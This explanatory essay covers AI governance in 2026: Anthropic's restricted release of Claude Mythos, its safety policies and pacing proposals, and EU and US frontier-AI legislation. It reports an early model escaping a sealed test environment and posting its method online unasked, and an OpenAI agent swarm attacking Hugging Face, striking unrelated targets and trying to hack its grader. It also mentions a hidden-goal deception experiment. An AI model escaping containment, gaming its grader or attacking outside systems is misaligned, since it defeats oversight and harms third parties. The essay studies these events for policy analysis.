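On 7 April 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* also describes a test in which researchers asked an early version to escape from a sealed computer environment and send one of them a message. The model did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

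Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software access to the model, with $100 million in credits, so that they could fix flaws in that software before others had models as capable. The number of organisations later rose to about 150, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 and thought it much better founded, since Anthropic could point to specific bugs while OpenAI had acted on a general worry.

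Safety may not have been Anthropic's only reason for holding back Claude Mythos. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests that the company was also short of computing power and would have struggled to serve the model to everyone. If so, Anthropic gave up less by holding it back than it appeared to.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a public version called Claude Fable 5, with safeguards to prevent hacking. It kept Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, for security researchers (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*).

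It is harder to say when a rival caught up. In April, Mythos scored 77.8% on a demanding test of software engineering, compared with 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But Anthropic's hacking tests compared Mythos only with its own earlier models, so they don't show how far ahead of competitors it started. An OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face that summer, so at least one competitor had a model capable of a real break-in within about five months, though a single attack doesn't establish that the model was as good as Mythos.

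Even a short lead probably helped here, because once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, the flaw stays closed when a rival releases its model. OpenAI had no comparable flaw to fix in 2019 and could only hope that people would use the extra months to become more sceptical of what they read.

### Who filled the gap

| Case | Replacement | Delay gained | Terms or safeguards afterwards | Effect on norms or law |
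|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Two students published a copy | About six months | Looser, since anyone could download the copy | Some developers copied the caution, others may have built copies in protest |
| Project Maven, 2018–19 | Another firm at once, then larger ones | None established | Mostly secret | Google banned weapons work, then dropped the ban in 2025 |
| Chatbots, 2022 | Character.AI, then OpenAI | Perhaps half a year | Mixed, with lawsuits against Character.AI | Google and Anthropic released their own within four months of ChatGPT |
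| Limits on military use, 2026 | OpenAI within about a day, Google in two months | None established | Weaker at Google, uncertain at OpenAI | One ruling for Anthropic and one against |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | A rival with real hacking ability within about five months | Nine weeks before a public version | Stronger, with safeguards against hacking | Restricted release returned after seven years |

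These cases give good support to the vacuum argument's first premise, that someone else will fill the gap, but less to its second, that the replacement will be worse. Google's 2026 contract is the clearest example of weaker terms, but the Pentagon had demanded those terms before Anthropic left.

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic easily because it already had contracts with three competitors. If all three had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or force a company to comply. Nobody knows whether it would have backed down. More than 900 Google employees had publicly urged their company to support Anthropic's position, but Anthropic's refusal alone achieved about as little as one trader's did in the uncapped UNICEF market.

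These five cases also probably make replacement look more common than it is. Journalists write about a refusal when employees protest, a rival signs the contract or a court gets involved. If a company quietly decides not to build something and nobody else builds it either, journalists usually don't cover it, and outsiders may never learn of the decision.

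## Anthropic's attempt to influence the field from the front

Anthropic has turned down contracts and held back models, but its founders decided not to stay out of frontier AI altogether. All seven had worked at OpenAI before they started the company in 2021. Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes their belief that leading on safety meant building advanced models as well as writing papers. One Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, was trying to create a version of Claude with a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. That experiment requires a capable model, although it doesn't have to be the most capable one.

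Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), gave a broader reason. By 2016 he was working on the risks of AI and wondering whether he should be in the field at all. He thought the danger depended on how developers trained, tested and guarded their models, and rejected the idea that the odds were fixed. If many companies could build powerful AI, a careful one might leave the world safer than it would otherwise be.

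### The race to the top

Anthropic says this should happen through a "race to the top". Rivals can adopt its safety methods once it publishes them. They may also copy its practices to compete for staff, and its detailed reports on risk should help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei talks most about recruitment. When somebody joins because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check how often this works.

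Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI." The two ideas need different evidence, because a company that wants to protect the world by building safe AI first has to win by a wide margin, whereas one that wants others to copy it has to be successful enough for them to notice.

But Amodei still wants to arrive first. In the same essay he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list of complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, according to which Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House issued its accord on superintelligence. That comment fits poorly with the November essay, where Amodei says that the race to the top still works from behind, only less powerfully. He also admits to a "real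 tension", because a leader has more influence on its rivals but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Which practices spread

The best evidence of influence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023. It was the first of the safety frameworks that developers now publish. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

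Anthropic was probably one cause among several. The British government had asked developers to set out their safety policies for its summit that November. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised governments they would write one. The later companies may have been following Anthropic or satisfying governments, which already had Anthropic's example to point to. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes a comment by Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, that other companies' substantive uptake had been "somewhat limited".

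Looser terms can spread the same way. In October 2024 Anthropic gave itself the option to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI adopted a similar clause in 2025. Nothing shows that OpenAI copied Anthropic, but much of the evidence that rivals copied Anthropic's better practices is also only that Anthropic adopted them first.

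Embedded evaluators are stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence. These are outside experts who get roughly the same access as a company's employees so that they can check what it does. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman announced soon afterwards that OpenAI would let independent evaluators in too. OpenAI had reasons of its own, since one of its models had attacked Hugging Face that summer. But companies had spent three years mostly choosing their own outside testers and deciding what to show them, so a change within weeks of Amodei's essay is unlikely to be a coincidence.

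OpenAI moved first on another costly measure. In late September, a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, so the company stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. The testers then told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway, which shows that a company can copy a practice such as safety testing without acting on the results.

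### How much Anthropic speeds things up

In Anthropic's early years, many people believed it had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Ruben Bloom, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, remembers employees telling him this in 2022 as a reason to worry less. Anthropic may never have made the promise formally, but Mowshowitz found no sign that anyone at the company corrected the impression. By April 2026, he thought Anthropic's models were clearly at the frontier.

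METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later investigated how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably explained most of the increase. The investigation also shows what Anthropic's openness can achieve, because METR needed deep access to carry it out. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

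Some of this speed would exist without Anthropic, since a rival with enough chips and good researchers might have found the same methods a few months later. Anthropic may also make building AI look more respectable. Glover worried about the same side effect from George's job in the weapons laboratory. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the commentator Liron Shapira as saying of Anthropic that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were sincerely worried, which arguably makes the effect stronger, because outsiders will trust their judgement more.

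### The promise to pause and its replacement

The 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards ready before a model reached the next level of dangerous capability, or else pause training or delay release. A footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 clause about rivals greatly widened that exception.

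Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, took effect on 24 February 2026 without the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the company recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Protection against theft by hackers working for a powerful state, for example, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic kept all the safeguards it already had.

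According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards for future models, which the company could lower if rivals did not match them. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment and other safety work, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company went ahead with them. The reports also cover models used only internally if they pose significant extra risks. Later updates let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside review of the reports and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should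 (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic justified the new policy as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

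This is the argument that worse actors will fill the gap if a developer stops, but its description of competitors soon fitted Anthropic badly, because six weeks later Claude Mythos Preview put Anthropic ahead. A sceptical blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, reports Amodei's later account that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". So Anthropic held back even though it had dropped its promise to do so. Mowshowitz had expected something like this, and put more hope in Anthropic taking a stand at a particular moment than in its promises to take one later.

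### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but later viewed it more favourably. As they saw it, a company that can't meet its own standard has three choices. It can pause and fall behind. It can use the exception it made for when rivals are reckless, which tempts it to argue that its own models add little risk even when they add a lot. Or it can drop the promise and explain why, which they thought was best. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

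They worried that, under the new one, a report that finds the risk too high but still defends the release will not persuade governments that the danger is serious, as an actual pause might have. They also worried that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress towards them. And they argued that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

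Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had announced the change openly, but thought it had broken a promise people had relied on. In 2023 Hubinger had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Thomas accepted that the policy had helped recruit people who worried about safety. He also wrote that employees, including himself, had shown poor judgement in making it sound more ironclad than it was. Even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it.

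The loss of trust matters more for the race to the top than for Anthropic's own models. A rival will find it easier to hold back if it believes Anthropic would do the same, and Anthropic's word is now weaker evidence that it would. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like Risk Reports.

Version 3 includes some conditional promises. Anthropic will follow its industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. It also says it will try to match a competitor's more effective safeguards when the cost is comparable. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, conditional promises like these are more useful than an unconditional one that nobody believes, but somebody has to check what the other companies are doing.

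Version 3 calls for its strongest protections once a model could double the rate of AI progress, compressing two years of progress into one. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably crossed this threshold, judging from the investigation that found a doubling. Anthropic could reasonably dispute this, because METR's comparison used a different base period and the lower end of its range was well short of two. Under the industry-wide recommendations, a developer that reaches this threshold should be able to make a strong argument that even hackers backed by top-tier states couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to research better security, log and analyse all its critical AI development, and publish Risk Reports that an outside expert has reviewed.

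### Why Amodei turned to pacing

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of the policy, defended it partly by arguing that there was no broad political will to slow AI down. One reader replied that Amodei could help create that will by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Amodei did part of this less than seven months after the new policy took effect.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He still opposed halting development. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because he did not see how researchers would have used the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for such dangers would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thought the models of 2026 could teach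 researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's reasoning resembles Bostrom's advice to move quickly until researchers have the real system and then pause. It's a good argument about laboratory research, but it leaves out lawmakers. If AI development had been slower in 2023, they could have used the time to write rules and hire experts, even if researchers could have learned little about deception from the models of the time. Amodei recognised the value of time for public debate, but counted it as a benefit of slowing down now.

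Two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He acknowledged that this was starting to happen at Anthropic too, so his own company was contributing to the speed that alarmed him.

The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed Amodei. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He noted that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

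He proposed three steps, which didn't have to happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic would do so at once without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where such agreements might be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators came first because without them nobody could verify the later promises.

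Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced support, according to Alberto. Their support doesn't prove there was enough political will for a slowdown in February, since the Hugging Face attack came later. But Semafor reported that month that Amodei and Hassabis had both suggested no company could slow down without help from regulators, and neither had yet tested how rivals would respond to a public proposal.

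Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk distracted from existing dangers, such as military AI that helps kill people. The AP also noted that the companies were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

### A six-week delay

In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for an American law on frontier AI:

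- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block releases, internal uses and training runs that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones.
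- The law would also pace the frontier itself. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to make its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, harder to steal. No incident prompted the delay, and he said Anthropic would extend it if necessary, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and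 was moving more than 100 other employees.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought the true figure was slightly higher.

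The group's forecasts come from a model in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. The model measures progress in "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as extra computing power, and estimates how much a company needs before AI can replace its programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to set this level by estimating how much AI already speeds up programmers and how quickly that gain is doubling, then extending the trend until it reaches the speed-up they expect from full automation. In this model, a policy's effect is the change it makes to the predicted dates.

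Anthropic's delay has little effect in the model because research continues while pretraining waits. Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale research would make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. The two assessments are also about different things. Anthropic could lose customers and much of its lead over OpenAI from a six-week delay that barely changes when some company builds a dangerous system.

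Lifland was more impressed by the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, the model predicts that AI able to do all AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That assumes the wait applied to every small improvement from January 2027, and the estimates are very uncertain. Lifland supported most of Amodei's legal proposals but thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than even the longer wait would provide.

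Outsiders also cannot easily confirm the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. The company had told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and it released new models on 9 November. Misleading investors carries legal risk, so the blog's author believed that Anthropic had moved something. A reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the pause was a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Embedded evaluators could confirm the delay if Anthropic let them publish the run's planned and actual start dates.

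The delay is still some evidence against the harshest reading of version 3. Mowshowitz had understood Karnofsky to mean that Anthropic should not slow down just because it couldn't prevent the theft of its models. In November, Anthropic slowed down partly for that reason. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost, and the six-week delay is a borderline case.

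### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signers accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while abandoning earlier commitments. They objected to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause and to its work on AI that improves itself. Anthropic's share filing had described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps build the next. The Center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting regulation.

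The signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and founders of Hugging Face and xAI. Some wanted AI to advance more slowly and others faster, so although they could agree that Anthropic had misled people, they probably could not agree on what it should do next.

Amodei had answered similar charges from Calvin in October. Calvin had cited Anthropic's $500 billion of computing deals, its heavy spending on AI research by AI, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei disputed some of these points and cited Anthropic's support for California's safety law, the delay to Mythos, the clash with the Pentagon, aggressive filters against biological misuse, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that these choices had been costly, but thought that other considerations had forced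 Anthropic to make several of them. In the November essay, Amodei admitted to many mistakes and said that Anthropic's record supported its overall strategy.

The two sides use different standards. The statement is about whether Anthropic is safe, while Amodei argues that the world is safer with Anthropic in it. One of StanislavKrym's readers put Amodei's argument in numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

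That is true if only one of them builds it. If both do and can fail independently, as in Carlsmith's example, the chance that neither ends in disaster is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, which is lower than the 60% chance if the rival builds it alone. To get back to 60%, Anthropic would have to use its influence to raise the rival's own chance of success to 75%.

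## What early and late lawmaking on AI produced

A legislature can compel Anthropic's rivals, which Anthropic itself can only persuade. Since 2021, some governments have written AI rules early and others have waited. California's first attempt failed, and it then tried again. Their record is the closest thing to a test of what Flynn and klevanoff predicted in 2017.

### The European Union's AI Act

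The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI by use, so a model that could be used for almost anything had no clear place in it. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. For "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, it would have required developers to assess risks, keep records and let people oversee the results.

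Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act late. National governments began drafting them at the end of 2021, and the European Parliament wrote stricter ones in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on the models themselves, and the negotiations nearly broke down. Under the compromise, developers must document their models, with some exemptions for open models. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the developer normally must also test for serious risks, reduce them, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act became law in August 2024, and these duties took effect a year later.

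The gap in the 2021 draft is good evidence for Flynn's side, because the drafters had spent two years on a scheme that left out the most important kind of AI. But a bill was already in progress when ChatGPT appeared, so Parliament could add to it within months. The Act took about 40 months from proposal to law. At the same pace, a new bill proposed when ChatGPT appeared would have become law around March 2026.

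The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and its vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The postponement received final approval on 29 June 2026, five weeks before the rules would have taken effect (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place.

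The oldest part of the Act is therefore late, while the part lawmakers added last is already in effect. One likely reason is that the high-risk rules depended on standards committees, which were slow. For general-purpose models, the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice in about ten months, and developers can sign it to show that they comply. Most of the leading American developers signed, though Meta refused. Collingridge would probably have approved, since a code is easier to correct than a statute.

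Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original deadline was practically impossible to meet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* also notes that the extensions leave the Act's risk-based framework unchanged. If Raposo is right about the rules, this is the path dependence Flynn feared, because European lawmakers found it easier to change a date than to rewrite the duties behind it. They could still amend the Act where the harm was obvious. The same package banned apps that make fake nude images of real people and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply.

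### Biden's executive order and the safety institutes

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports regular but never finished it.

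An order is much quicker to issue than a statute but also much easier to undo. Only one party supported this order, as Green-Lowe complained.

California's lawmakers used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in their 2024 bill, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the same figure in the later state laws and in a federal draft. A number that officials chose quickly in 2023 now largely defines "frontier" in American law, though the order itself is no longer in force. As described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the main federal bill would let a new Commerce Department official raise the threshold but includes no stated power to lower it. The official would need that power if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

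The safety institutes outlasted the order. Britain and the United States both announced one in the first days of November 2023, and neither institute could force a company to hand over a model. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Testing continued after both institutes dropped "safety" from their names. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to submit models to the American institute, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had done so by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

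By then the Trump administration wanted more testing. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed officials, and that on 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier version had allowed 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* adds that an early, unsigned draft would have made the tests mandatory. The administration finished the details in August, but a White House official would not describe them to CBS News.

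This sequence supports Leicht's forecast that real events would persuade officials whom warnings had not. It also supports Winter and Bullock's case for building expertise early, because in 2026 the administration already had a testing institute with staff and company agreements. However, the new tests are voluntary, which makes them weaker than the compulsory reporting that Biden introduced and Trump revoked. The institute probably survived a change of party partly because it had never imposed requirements on anyone.

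### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026. The state could have sued them when a violation caused harm or threatened public safety.

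Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it regulated models by size and cost, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it was not based on an empirical study of where AI was heading. These objections resemble Flynn's case for waiting. But Newsom also wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. On the same day he announced that a group of academics would help the state work out better rules.

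Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Companies training frontier models must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employee whistleblowers. It left out the earlier bill's duty of care, shutdown requirement and audits.

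New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul won changes that brought it close to SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which restored the outside audits.

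| Bill | Report serious incidents within | Outside audits | Highest fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | 72 hours | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of the model's training cost, then 30% | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | 15 days | None | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027 |
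| SB 315, Illinois | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Enacted in July 2026 |

Fines shrank the most between SB 1047 and SB 53. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $10 million. SB 53 allows $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a plan and a much smaller share for the leading companies. Under the European Act, a developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

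### Whether the defeat helped or hurt

There is decent evidence that SB 1047 prepared the way for later laws. The academics advising Newsom favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections in their June 2025 report, and Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around their advice the next month. New York and Illinois then borrowed the design, and the Future of Privacy Forum finds most of it in the June 2026 federal draft. Leicht writes in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that the people who wanted to accelerate AI "ultimately shrugged and accepted" SB 53.

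OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but by June 2026 its public position had changed, and it was calling for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release and for independent audits. The Decoder points out that such rules would also suit a large company with cheap Chinese competitors.

There is also evidence that positions hardened. Leicht calls SB 1047 the first major skirmish in frontier AI policy and thinks people still view the subject through the divisions it created. Some of the industry's campaign money followed those divisions. Opposition also extended to much milder bills. In Utah, the Republican lawmaker Doug Fiefia proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, roughly what SB 53 requires, along with a plan to protect children who use their chatbots. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White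 House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the Senate.

Comparing the four states helps a little. Only California had already lost a major fight over frontier AI, yet New York's sponsors had to give up most of their proposed fines and Utah's bill failed. Opposition could therefore be strong where nobody had fought before, which fits Green-Lowe's view that a bill brings out its opponents whenever it appears. However, the states are not independent tests, because lobbyists and the White House work across the whole country, and people who learned from SB 1047 could use the lessons in Utah. Both readings are probably partly right.

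Even on the more charitable reading, the defeat of SB 1047 delayed outside audits. The bill's audits would have started in January 2026, and the first ones under state law will now start in 2028, in Illinois. OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. An auditor might have missed the weakness behind that attack, but no American law that year required anyone outside the company to look for it.

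Passing a law early did not guarantee that it would last either. Colorado passed a broad law in May 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators put off its start date, and xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people, so the original never took effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's experience is the clearest American case for waiting, though the original law concerned everyday uses of AI and covered far more businesses than the frontier laws do.

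### The attempts to override state laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. Its main fights over AI regulation have been about whether to preempt state laws, and the proposed terms have changed a great deal.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would stop | Federal safety rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Most rules on AI, for ten years and later five | None |
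| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Laws the administration calls "onerous", through lawsuits and withheld grants | None |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft | Laws on how companies develop models, for three years | Published plans, incident reports, audits every six months |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports | Similar rules, plus power to suspend a dangerous model |
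| November 2026 | Representative Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Similar rules, plus disclosure and audits of AI that helps build AI |

The moratorium came close to passing. The House approved it by a single vote in May 2025 as part of the budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, but the opposition was smaller than that count suggests, because even its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to drop it after a compromise collapsed. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed to get preemption into the annual defence bill.

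Trump's order of 11 December 2025 set up a group in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and made states with laws the administration disliked ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order works mainly by making states fear lawsuits and lost funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

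Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote both of the 2026 bills in the table. Their June draft offered an exchange in which states would lose power over how companies build models and the federal government would gain some. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected, calling state lawmakers a "backstop" while Congress stalled, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

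In July the pair introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. By mid-September eleven other parts of the package had cleared a committee, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and on the 19th Trahan released an outline that would let stronger state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

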